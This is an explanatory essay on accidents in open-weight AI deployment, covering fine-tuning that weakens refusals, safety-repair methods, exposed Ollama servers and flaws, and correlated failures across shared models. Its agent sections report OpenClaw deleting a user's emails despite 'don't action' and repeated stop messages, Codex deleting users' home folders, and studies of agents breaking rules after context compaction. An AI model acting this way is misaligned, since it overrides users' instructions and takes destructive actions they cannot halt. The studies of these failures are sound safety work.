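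Seth and colleagues' closest example to an accident is a model that assesses loan applications. They fine-tuned it on 1,035 loan decisions, and its score for decision quality rose from 0.34 to 0.52. Its refusal rate on general harmful prompts fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, so a routine safety check would have given little cause for concern. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of answers that used protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. A lender using such a model could break its own rules without anyone intending to discriminate.

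The case is suggestive at best. The fair-lending prompts were designed to draw out bad answers, and the model did badly on them even before fine-tuning. All the fair-lending percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the test may have had only 24 prompts. If so, biased answers rose from 16 to 23, and refusals fell from two to none.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Seth and colleagues built SafeTune, a software library that collects many repair methods and sorts them into four families. The quickest kind puts back what safety training contributes. The repairer gives a copy of the original model extra safety training, subtracts the original weights, and adds the difference to the damaged model:

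repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (safety-trained weights − original weights)

Applying the patch takes seconds, and the number α sets its strength. A second family of methods repeats the fine-tuning with added protection for the safety training. This takes hours and requires the fine-tuning data, which people who download someone else's derivative usually don't have. Unlearning trains the finished model against examples of harmful content, which someone has to supply. Steering adjusts the model's activations as it runs, without changing the weights.

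After training on code, Llama-3.2-3B refused only 14% of harmful prompts, compared with 78% for the model as Meta released it. The quick patch raised the refusal rate to 68%, protected retraining to 89% and unlearning to 99%. These figures cover only harmful prompts, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. One method reduced a model's score on school maths problems to zero, and seven others barely improved on unprotected training.

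Vishnubhotla and colleagues got mixed results with SafeLoRA, a widely used method that pulls fine-tuning changes back towards the developer's safety training. For Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on science questions, the safest setting reduced harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55% to 46%. For Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on maths, SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy.

Han and Takahashi designed a patch for deployers who have neither the training data nor the time to retrain. They calculate a safety direction v, much like r, from the developer's original model, and change selected blocks of weights in the derivative. For a block W, the change is

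ΔW = λ v (vᵀW)

If the block used to output y, it now outputs y + λ(v · y)v. With λ = 0.2, the part of y along v grows by 20% and the rest stays the same. Calculating v takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The same patch fits every derivative of the original model, and a deployer can remove it.

On the Llama group, the patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original's 55.8. Wrongful refusals became slightly more common, and three of the eight models did worse overall. The side effects were larger on derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B, where safety rose by 5.6 points but the score for accepting harmless requests fell by 7.6. The gains may be smaller in ordinary use, because Han and Takahashi calculated v from prompts in the same collections they used for testing. The judges sometimes changed their verdict even though the opening of the answer was nearly the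 same.

Prevention is sometimes easier. Lee and colleagues found that freezing some layers during training helped preserve refusals when the data accidentally included a few harmful examples, but failed when it included many. The written instruction that worked on the audio models is even easier to use. As Seth and colleagues point out, the person who did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to take such steps, whatever the law requires of them.

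A general repair can miss the fault that matters to a particular deployer. After patching and steering, the loan model refused 97.5% of general harmful prompts, more than before fine-tuning, and its decision quality was higher than ever. But it cited protected characteristics in 83% of its answers to the fair-lending prompts, up from 67% before fine-tuning.

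## Exposed servers, excessive permissions and missing updates

A deployer can cause an accident through the software around a model, even without changing the model's weights. Three common mistakes are opening a private server to the internet, giving an agent more access than its task needs, and running software with a known fault.

### How a private server becomes public

Ollama is a free program that runs open-weight models on the user's own machine. Other programs, such as a code editor, send it prompts over a network connection. By default, Ollama accepts connections only at the address 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to connect to itself, so no other machine can reach it. Changing the address to 0.0.0.0 makes Ollama accept connections from every network the computer is on. If the computer has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can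 then use the model.

Many people make the change so that colleagues or other servers can share one machine with a powerful graphics processor, as Hartmann explains in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*. Ollama doesn't warn them or require a password. Users have requested password protection since 2023, according to LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*. In 2024, Ollama's founder turned down a volunteer's working code for this and recommended putting a separate program in front of Ollama to check who is connecting. LeakIX complains that nobody follows this advice, but its scan could only find servers whose owners hadn't followed it.

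An outsider who finds an open server can run the model at the owner's expense. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that outsiders can also delete models or add new ones with different standing instructions. Its author deleted a model on a private test server without needing any credentials. Deliberately doing this to a stranger's server is misuse, even though carelessness made it possible. But people can also do damage without malice. A student who mistakes a clinic's open server for a free public service could fill it with long jobs and leave the clinic's staff waiting.

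### How many servers are open

The most detailed survey is *Silent Brothers*, which the security research group SentinelLABS carried out with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, the survey found 175,108 machines in 130 countries running Ollama and reachable from the public internet. Of these, 36% were observed only once. About 23,000 machines, or 13%, were observed more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the 7.23 million observations.

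About 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, the ability to request actions such as running code or reading a file. SentinelLABS considers tool-enabled hosts without proper access controls the most severe risk in its survey. But an Ollama server only passes on the model's request to use a tool, and a separate program must carry it out. The 48% figure therefore measures how many hosts had a model suited to agent work. The number that had connected the model to anything important is smaller but unknown.

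The owners were on more than 4,000 networks, but they mostly chose the same few models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families, in that order, whether measured by hosts, observations or days online. The compressed format Q4_K_M, which stores most weights in about four bits each, appeared on 48% of hosts, so a fault in it could affect many unrelated owners at once.

Other counts of open Ollama servers range from about 1,000 to 300,000. LeakIX found 12,269 in February 2026, and insecurestack found more than 25,000 in April. In May, Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) put the number at about 300,000 without explaining the method. The counts differ partly because SentinelLABS added up every host it saw in almost ten months, while LeakIX and insecurestack each took a snapshot. A long-running count can also include the same home computer more than once if its internet address changes.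 SentinelLABS's core of 23,000 persistent hosts is much closer to the two snapshots.

The counts also depend on the search method. Researchers at Cisco got the lowest count, 1,139 in September 2025, using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. insecurestack ran the same search seven months later and got 22 times as many results. It attributes part of the rise to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama, so the true growth was probably smaller.

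The scans seem to differ on who owns the servers. LeakIX found many of its servers at cloud companies and concluded that they did not belong to hobbyists at home. SentinelLABS placed 56% of its hosts on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers. Both descriptions could be accurate. Rented servers tend to run continuously, while home machines are online only some of the time, so a one-time scan finds a larger share of the rented ones.

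Tens of thousands of servers are probably open at any one time, but most do little. When insecurestack sampled 254 hosts in the European Union, only 8% to 12% had a model loaded and ready to answer. Nobody knows how many private Ollama servers exist, so these scans cannot show what share of deployers leave their servers open.

### Agents with more access than they need

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, can read its owner's email, send messages and run commands on the owner's computer. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, first used it to send himself a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and also wrote to random contacts, according to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026). The article gives no technical cause. OpenClaw's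 creator, Peter Steinberger, replied that the software was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people" who understood the risks.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots, in which she tells the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. It continued until she ran to her computer and shut it down.

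Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers later told Yue about OpenClaw's built-in command, which responds to the plain message "stop". Yue's messages, "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", may not have triggered it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* mentions hundreds of deleted emails, whereas AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them.

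Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had become overconfident. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, an automatic shortening of the agent's working text. She believes her instruction disappeared during it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that the public has no session logs to confirm this. Another user on X suspected instructions to be proactive had caused the deletions. Yue replied, in a post that Windows Central quotes, that she had removed every such instruction she could find but might have missed one.

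### How an agent can lose an instruction

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's context window fills up with the user's instructions, the commands the agent has run and everything it has read. Before the window overflows, the agent program has a model write a summary, then replaces most of the older text with it. The summary usually covers the goal and the progress so far, but it may leave out a condition from the start of the conversation, in which case the model continues the job without that condition in its context.

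Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the inbox case in the laboratory with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They asked an agent to suggest deletions and not to act until told to, let it read emails until its context was compacted, and then prompted it to continue without giving it permission to delete anything. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, rather than suggesting deletions.

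The summary included the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The 100 sessions combined 20 random starting points with five ways of saying "continue", so they were probably not fully independent.

Compaction also damaged long histories more. In one set of agent records, the best summaries kept about 90% of instructions of this kind from a 10,000-token history, and the share fell as the history grew to 100,000 tokens. That would explain why Yue's procedure worked on a small inbox but failed on a large one.

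Closed models also break rules after their context is compacted. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, such as a spending limit or a ban on emailing outsiders, and later asked them to do something it prohibited. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of trials. The rate ranged from 0% (GLM-5.1) to 59% (Kimi-K2.5) among the open-weight models, and from 4% (Gemini-3.5-flash) to 41% (GPT-5.4-mini) among the closed ones. With only 27 trials per model and so much variation within each group, these results give little reason to think that open weights make the problem worse.

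Chen's rates may be higher than in ordinary use because the summaries were deliberately short. When Chen varied the length in another test, the average rate rose from 7% with a 300-word limit to 28% with a 15-word limit. The rate can also depend on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

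An AI agent can lose more of its safety rules as a long job goes on. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) tested Claude Code's summary instructions on Anthropic's closed model Sonnet 4.6. The summaries kept 53% of safety rules after one round of compaction and 10% after five.

Whether an agent still follows a rule after compaction depends heavily on where the user put the rule. In a smaller test, Chen found that rule-breaking did not increase after compaction when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many agent programs keep whole. It rose by 50 percentage points when the user had typed the rule into the conversation, as Yue had. Tom's Hardware adds that a rule in OpenClaw's memory file effectively survives compaction. In Chen's test, however, rules stored as memory entries were lost almost as often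 as typed ones, so a deployer has to check whether the program reloads them.

The safest arrangement is to enforce permissions with software outside the model, because a model can lose or ignore an instruction to ask first. Yue's agent needed only read access to her emails to suggest deletions. If it had been unable to delete any, the same loss of context would have produced at worst a bad list of suggestions.

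### Which models the agents used

Neither Yue's posts nor the report on Boyd names the model behind the agent. OpenClaw works with both closed and open-weight models. The reviewer in MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* ran it on Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 around the time of the two accidents. The release notes for OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* mention support for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a guided setup for local models. Wang and colleagues describe their own setup, which included gpt-oss-120b, as "consistent with" Yue's incident, but that is not evidence that she used this model.

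The two cases therefore show what can happen when people give an agent broad access, but not that open weights contributed. They are also too few to show how common such accidents are. Yue's case became famous largely because of her job, and most people who lose emails to an agent probably don't make the news.

Closed-model agents have done similar damage. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison, said this happened most often when users had given the coding agent Codex full access and run it without its protective sandbox. The model tried to create a temporary home folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, then deleted the real one by mistake.

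### Why fixes arrive unevenly

In February 2026, the security company Cyera reported a serious flaw in Ollama to its maintainers. Anyone who could reach an Ollama server could obtain part of its memory, which might contain users' conversations, system prompts or passwords for other services. The flaw was in Ollama's code, so a server was vulnerable regardless of which model it ran or how safely that model behaved.

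The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-7482 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, its entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says it affects every Ollama version before 0.17.1. The entry also confirms that Ollama is private by default but that many people use the 0.0.0.0 setting. Cyera's advisory says Ollama is not private by default, but SentinelLABS and Hartmann both agree with the NVD entry.

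The maintainers released a fix in about three weeks, on 24 February by Hartmann's account. Their release notes described new features and did not mention security, so administrators had no reason to install it quickly. According to Cyera's published timeline, its researcher warned the maintainers on 26 February that users would not know an unlabelled fix was urgent.

A catalogue number would have helped, because many companies use scanning software that compares their programs with the catalogue. Ollama asked Cyera's researcher to apply for one. The researcher applied on 2 March to MITRE, which runs the catalogue, and was still waiting in late April. Another organisation, Echo, then assigned a number within two days, and the entry became public on 1 May. For about two months, Ollama users could download the fix, but scanners that relied on the catalogue could not show that they needed it.

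Automatic updates can close this kind of gap, but Hartmann describes two separate flaws in Ollama's updater for Windows that could let an attacker install other software in place of an update. He recommended switching off automatic downloads until a fix was available. As of 12 May, the maintainers had finished the fix but had not yet released it. Anyone who followed his advice had to watch for the new version and install it by hand.

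Some owners take much longer to update. LeakIX estimated that about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers it found, or 8%, still ran versions with a different serious flaw more than a year after that flaw received its catalogue number in 2024. The other 92% did not have that flaw, though some may have been new installations rather than updated ones.

Cyera warned that the 2026 flaw could affect 300,000 servers, but it did not say how many had installed the fix by May. It demonstrated the leak on its own server and reported no confirmed theft from anyone else. Cyera sells data-security products, so it benefits from presenting the danger as large. The episode is strong evidence that fixes reach self-run servers unevenly, but weak evidence of how much harm the delay caused.

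### Why nobody can recall published weights

A fault in the weights is harder to correct than a fault in Ollama. Ollama's maintainers can fix their program without changing the model files on users' disks, but fixing a model means replacing its file. A weight file doesn't check for updates or expire, so every existing copy will still run after the developer has replaced or withdrawn the original.

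The publisher of an open-weight model has no register of who runs it, whereas a car manufacturer that discovers a dangerous brake can usually write to the registered owners. Even SentinelLABS, which could see the hosts' internet addresses, could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the method.

Sometimes the faulty model has an advantage for a particular deployer, such as better results on the deployer's own documents. The deployer may then keep it and add a safeguard. That is often reasonable, but it means a developer can never declare a fault in a published model fully repaired.

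Unlike a weight publisher, the provider of a hosted model can search its logs for similar failures, contact the affected customers, restrict an account, block a dangerous kind of request or replace the model for everyone. In the Codex case, OpenAI worked out from only a handful of reports which settings the affected users had in common.

A provider can also withdraw a model. Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison reproduces. The suspension was due to a US export control, not an accident, but a provider could suspend a dangerously faulty model in the same way, with effect from every customer's next request.

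These powers help more with the second accident than with the first. If Yue's agent was using a closed model, the provider could in principle have cut off the agent's access, but it was unlikely to notice one unusual inbox within a few minutes. The provider also could not have fixed OpenClaw's compaction, which ran on Yue's own computer.

Central control also has drawbacks for customers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it moved ChatGPT's users to the new model whether they wanted it or not. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes complaints from people whose workflows had broken. A deployer with its own copy of the weights avoids such forced changes.

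### Closed models and the privacy of self-hosting

Defenders of open-weight models can fairly reply that users of closed models make the same mistakes, and the evidence on permissions supports them. People gave GPT-5.6 too much access, and instructions disappeared from the contexts of both closed and open-weight models. Switching every agent to a closed model would not have removed the agents' ability to delete files.

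The reply is weaker for exposed servers and late updates. A customer of a hosted model can leak a password, but has no model server to leave exposed, and the provider installs fixes on its own machines. Anyone who runs a model themselves has to secure and update the server. A large company may have staff who do this well, but a three-person firm may have nobody who knows the server needs updating.

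Privacy is still a good reason to keep data on one's own machines, despite the extra work. Hartmann notes that Mac and Linux laptops that kept Ollama's private setting were not exposed to the memory flaw. People who shared an open server were most at risk, because one leak could have revealed every user's conversations.

Self-hosting also limits the size of a single leak. A break-in at one clinic's server exposes only that clinic's conversations, rather than those of the millions of customers a large provider might have. But a clinic that self-hosts to protect its patients gets this benefit only if someone keeps the server private and up to date.

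## How shared models make separate deployments fail together

If a thousand clinics run the same model, a fault in the model can affect many of them on the same day, whereas a leak from one clinic's server affects only that clinic. Failures caused by a shared model are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together because they share a cause.

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is 10 whether or not the failures are correlated, but correlation affects how far a single day can stray from that average. If N deployers each fail with probability p, and every pair of them has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

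√(N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ])

Here ρ is 0 if failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Even a small ρ makes a large difference, because 1,000 deployers form almost half a million pairs.

| Correlation | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance of more than 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 32 | 65% | 3% |
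| 1 (one common cause) | 10 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

With a single common cause, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 fail. The last two columns of the middle row assume a beta-binomial distribution, a standard model in which all deployers share a failure rate that varies from day to day. In that row, nothing fails on about two days in three, so deployers could easily go weeks with little trouble and conclude that their systems are safer than they are.

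Correlation between failures is dangerous when damage grows faster than the number of failures. When one hospital's booking system fails, nearby hospitals can take its patients, but when every hospital in the region has the same failure at the same time, none of them can. If every failure costs $1,000 regardless of the others, correlation doesn't change the long-run cost, which depends only on the average number of failures.

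### From a shared fault to a shared failure

Deployers can share a fault and still fail independently, like the 10,000 companies in the earlier Qwen example. The companies would fail together only if something triggered the fault at many of them at once.

If a tax office changes the layout of a form, every accounting agent built on a particular model might misread the same box in the same week. A date, a false news report or an update that everyone installs could also make many agents fail at once. Open-weight deployers may be especially prone to this, because the owners of the exposed servers described earlier had mostly chosen the same few model families.

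### How sharing can do harm in normal conditions

A monoculture exists when many deployers depend on the same model, component or software. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field of an identical crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if no such disaster occurs.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a ranking from an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the candidate at the top of its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

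If both firms use the algorithm, the late firm has to settle for the algorithm's second choice. With its own evaluator, it would have a fresh opinion, and it could hire the evaluator's favourite unless the early firm had already taken that person. For two equally accurate rankings, the late firm's average gain from having its own is

chance that the two favourites differ × average of (value of own favourite − value of own second choice) when they differ

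An algorithm that is only slightly better than a human may not make up for losing this gain. Each firm may still prefer to buy it, because it benefits from choosing better whenever it hires early. But a firm that chooses more accurately also leaves weaker candidates for its rival, and it has no reason to consider that effect. Both firms can end up worse off than if neither had bought the algorithm.

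The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. With three candidates and one set of assumptions, the hired candidates were worth about 4% less in total. With three firms and four candidates, the average value per firm fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some other assumptions about ranking errors, sharing made no difference or helped. A much more accurate algorithm is also better for everyone. The proof shows that such a loss is possible, but gives little reason to expect a large one.

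It also applies only to firms that compete for the same people, so it doesn't cover two clinics writing letters to their own patients. But a fresh opinion is useful in other settings too. If a hospital's agent drafts a prescription and a pharmacy's agent checks it, the check is less useful when both agents run on the same model.

### Shared training data and shared parents

Many deployers run different derivatives of the same parent model. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested the hypothesis that systems built from shared components fail the same people more often. They measured this with a ratio:

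rate at which all the systems fail the same person ÷ rate expected if they failed independently

For example, if three lenders' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.1% of applicants. If the actual figure is 0.5%, the ratio of actual to expected shared rejections is 5.

In experiments on credit and census records, models that shared training data usually failed more of the same people. For several prediction tasks, the researchers compared models that all learned from the same people's records with models that each learned from different people's. Error rates were almost identical in both cases, so a deployer who tested only its own model's accuracy would not have seen the difference.

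Sharing a parent model did not consistently make models fail together. In one experiment, the researchers built models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch had more failures in common than models derived from CLIP, a general image model. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models derived from it.

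In the text experiments, derivatives of the language model RoBERTa had the most failures in common when the researchers kept its weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on its output. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced this overlap. A method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged also reduced it, so the number of weights two derivatives share is a poor guide to how similarly they will fail.

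These were small models that sorted images and text into categories, so the results may not apply to modern agents. But they suggest that fine-tuning can remove some of a parent's characteristic errors, just as it can remove refusals. Quantization involves no new examples, so a quantized copy probably keeps most of its parent's faults.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, most of them open-weight, and from 71 open-weight and closed models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For every pair of models, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HELM, they agreed 60%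 of the time, compared with 33% at random.

Kim and colleagues found that models with a common origin agreed more often on their wrong answers. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an underlying architecture added 7.6. Two average models that shared neither still agreed about 40% of the time, so most of the agreement had some other source. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after controlling for developer and architecture.

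The researchers then simulated a job market using real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a language model chosen at random, about 20% received none. Some exclusion is reasonable, because some applicants are a poor fit for the job.

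Correlation also had benefits in this simulation. When all firms used one model, the applicants it favoured got several offers and could take the job they liked best. Firms made their best hires when they used the latest model from each developer. Those models were more correlated than a random selection, but they were also more accurate, and the accuracy mattered more.

A serious challenge to these measurements comes partly from the same researchers. Two students who have never met will both struggle with the hardest questions in an exam, so their errors will overlap even if neither copied. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option:

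chance of judging an option correctly = Φ(a × ability + d)

A higher *d* means the option is easier to judge, *a* measures how much ability matters for it, and Φ converts the total into a probability. Once the analysis accounted for difficulty, the unexplained correlation between models shrank sharply and became slightly negative for some pairs.

That doesn't settle the matter, because the method infers difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models in a dataset are alike, their shared weaknesses will look like difficult questions. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation almost vanished, because any question that all of them missed looked hard. It came back as they added models from other developers. The leaderboard data can't show which explanation is right.

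How to prevent a joint failure depends on its cause. If a task is hard for any language model, switching to another developer's model won't help, but if the models fail together because they were trained similarly, a differently trained model might succeed.

Copies of a single model overlap even more heavily. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives error correlations for open-weight models answering 50 prediction questions. Between separate runs of the same model, the average correlation was 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral model. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

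effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Ten copies of a model with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Question difficulty probably also explains some of the correlation, but a company that asks a model to check its own work should still expect to miss many errors.

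### More capable models and the variance floor

If models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate, progress in AI could make individual systems safer but simultaneous failures more likely. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) examines this possibility using simulated financial markets.

Each trader's order can be divided into two parts. One part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price toward that value. The remainder comes from anything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend. If traders' remainders are independent, they largely cancel out in a big market.

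To see what happens when they are correlated, let σ² be the variance of one trader's remainder and ρ the average correlation between two traders. The variance of the total is the sum of N individual variances, each σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more traders join, (1 − ρ)σ²/N shrinks towards zero, but ρσ², the variance floor, stays the same. Ross and colleagues estimated this floor at 0.010 for their models, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so combining any number of such models would remove at most about half of the variance.

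The estimate comes from the responses of seven models, most of them closed, to 64 trading scenarios. The researchers averaged each model's responses to a scenario, subtracted the part that the price gap explained, and compared the remainders for all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had more strongly correlated remainders. Capability and a shared provider together explained 48% or 58% of the variation in these correlations, depending on the measure of capability, but sharing a provider made no significant difference by itself.

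The sample is small, and the 21 pairs are not independent observations. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could greatly affect the result. The remainders may not be mistakes, because the scenarios also included trends and analysts' views, and capable models may have reacted to them in the same sensible way.

Kim and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence of a link between capability and correlated errors because it covers hundreds of models. But accurate models get the easy questions right, so a larger share of their errors probably comes from questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models agree on an answer marked wrong. Greater capability may well make errors more correlated, but neither study isolates its effect.

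Ross and colleagues next put AI agents into a simulated market for a single asset. These runs used only closed models, from Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini families. In each run, copies of one model traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. When the agents had accurate information, the price followed the true value more closely as their share of the market grew.

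The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The price now strayed further from the true value as the agents' share grew. In a market of agents alone, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with misleading ones, depending on the model.

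Agreement between agents therefore helped or hurt depending on the quality of what they all read. The experiment is less informative about the effect of sharing a model. Each run used only one model, with three repetitions per setting, so the results can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. The misleading comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so some of the damage may have come from agents following instructions. People might also have made this mistake if they had all read the same false report.

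Automated traders have moved real markets together before. In the Flash Crash of 2010, which Ross and colleagues cite as a precedent, algorithms with similar trading rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value. Similar rules were enough to make these algorithms act together, even though they were not language models.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers giving their own views, derive a similar floor for severe losses in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their theory, adding more agents built on one model can't dilute the losses from a fault in that model, so they recommend setting limits in advance on dependence on any single model. Their numbers are illustrative and don't measure how high the floor is in practice.

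### The case for sharing a model

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the common objections to shared algorithms in areas such as hiring and lending fail, and that the better objections are not decisive. They doubt, for instance, that a shared algorithm makes an applicant more likely to be rejected by every employer. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof that sharing can do harm, but the two positions are compatible because the harm could be rare or small.

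Sharing a model also helps prevent accidents. If one accounting firm discovers that its model misreads a tax form, that finding applies to every other firm using the model, and one fix can work for all those that install it. If the same firms used 50 unrelated models, someone would have to find and fix the faults in each.

A better-tested shared model might reduce each deployer's chance of failing from 1% to 0.5%. Among 1,000 deployers, the expected number of failures would fall from 10 to 5, even if any failure would hit all of them at once. That is a clear improvement if the failures are misfiled invoices, but if the deployers are hospitals, a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 fail at once could be much worse than ten scattered failures.

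A shared error also does harm only if it influences a decision. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, though Spiro gives 1.3.

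Spiro then looked for signs that these errors had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The human forecasts shifted towards the models' answers, but also towards the actual outcomes. After allowing for the shift towards outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

The result is only mildly reassuring. The test had just a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. An office worker who trusts an assistant's answer may be easier to influence, and when an agent acts without approval, no person can catch an error before it acts.

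### Whether using different suppliers helps

Using several suppliers limits the damage from a fault in one model. Suppose half of the 1,000 deployers use one model and half use another, and each model has an independent 1% chance of failing everywhere at once. Compared with all deployers using one such model, this lowers the chance that all 1,000 fail from 1% to 0.01%, but raises the chance that at least 500 fail from 1% to about 2%, because either model could fail. The average number of deployers that fail stays at 10.

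In practice, the two models' failures would probably not be independent. Kim and colleagues found substantial agreement between models from different developers, and Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a developer. Using models from different suppliers should still protect against a peculiarity of one model, such as Qwen's attempted upload, but it offers less protection against errors that come from similar training data.

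Using different models may do little if the deployers' systems all react to the same event. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) simulates automated wealth managers that use the same market data and risk models. When prices fall, the managers sell, which pushes prices down further and can trigger more selling. Spreading the managers across more AI providers did not reduce market-wide selling, but making their automated rules less synchronised did. By the same reasoning, open-weight deployers might gain more from installing an update on different days than from choosing different models.

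A company that wants several models to check one another can measure how much the models differ instead of relying on brand names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models. They zipped pairs of answers together. The more patterns the answers had in common, the smaller the combined file. They then corrected for answer length and how often each character appeared.

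Pairs of models with less structure in common were less likely to give the same wrong answers in ten unrelated sets of tests. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Tieman and Markou also used the structural measure to choose groups of five models that answered by majority vote. These groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. That gain is useful for a company willing to run five models, but the tests covered questions with fixed answers, not agents' actions. The method also requires someone to choose the group, and nobody chooses the mix of models across thousands of separate deployers.

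*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyzes mathematically when several models can avoid failing on the same case. It models the probability that k models, each making yes-or-no decisions, are all wrong about a particular person.

Sometimes a model is wrong because of chance events in training, such as the random numbers used to initialize it. Retraining on the same data with new random numbers may then give the right answer. If the training method is accurate enough and gives stable results across datasets, the chance that all k models trained this way are wrong falls exponentially as k grows.

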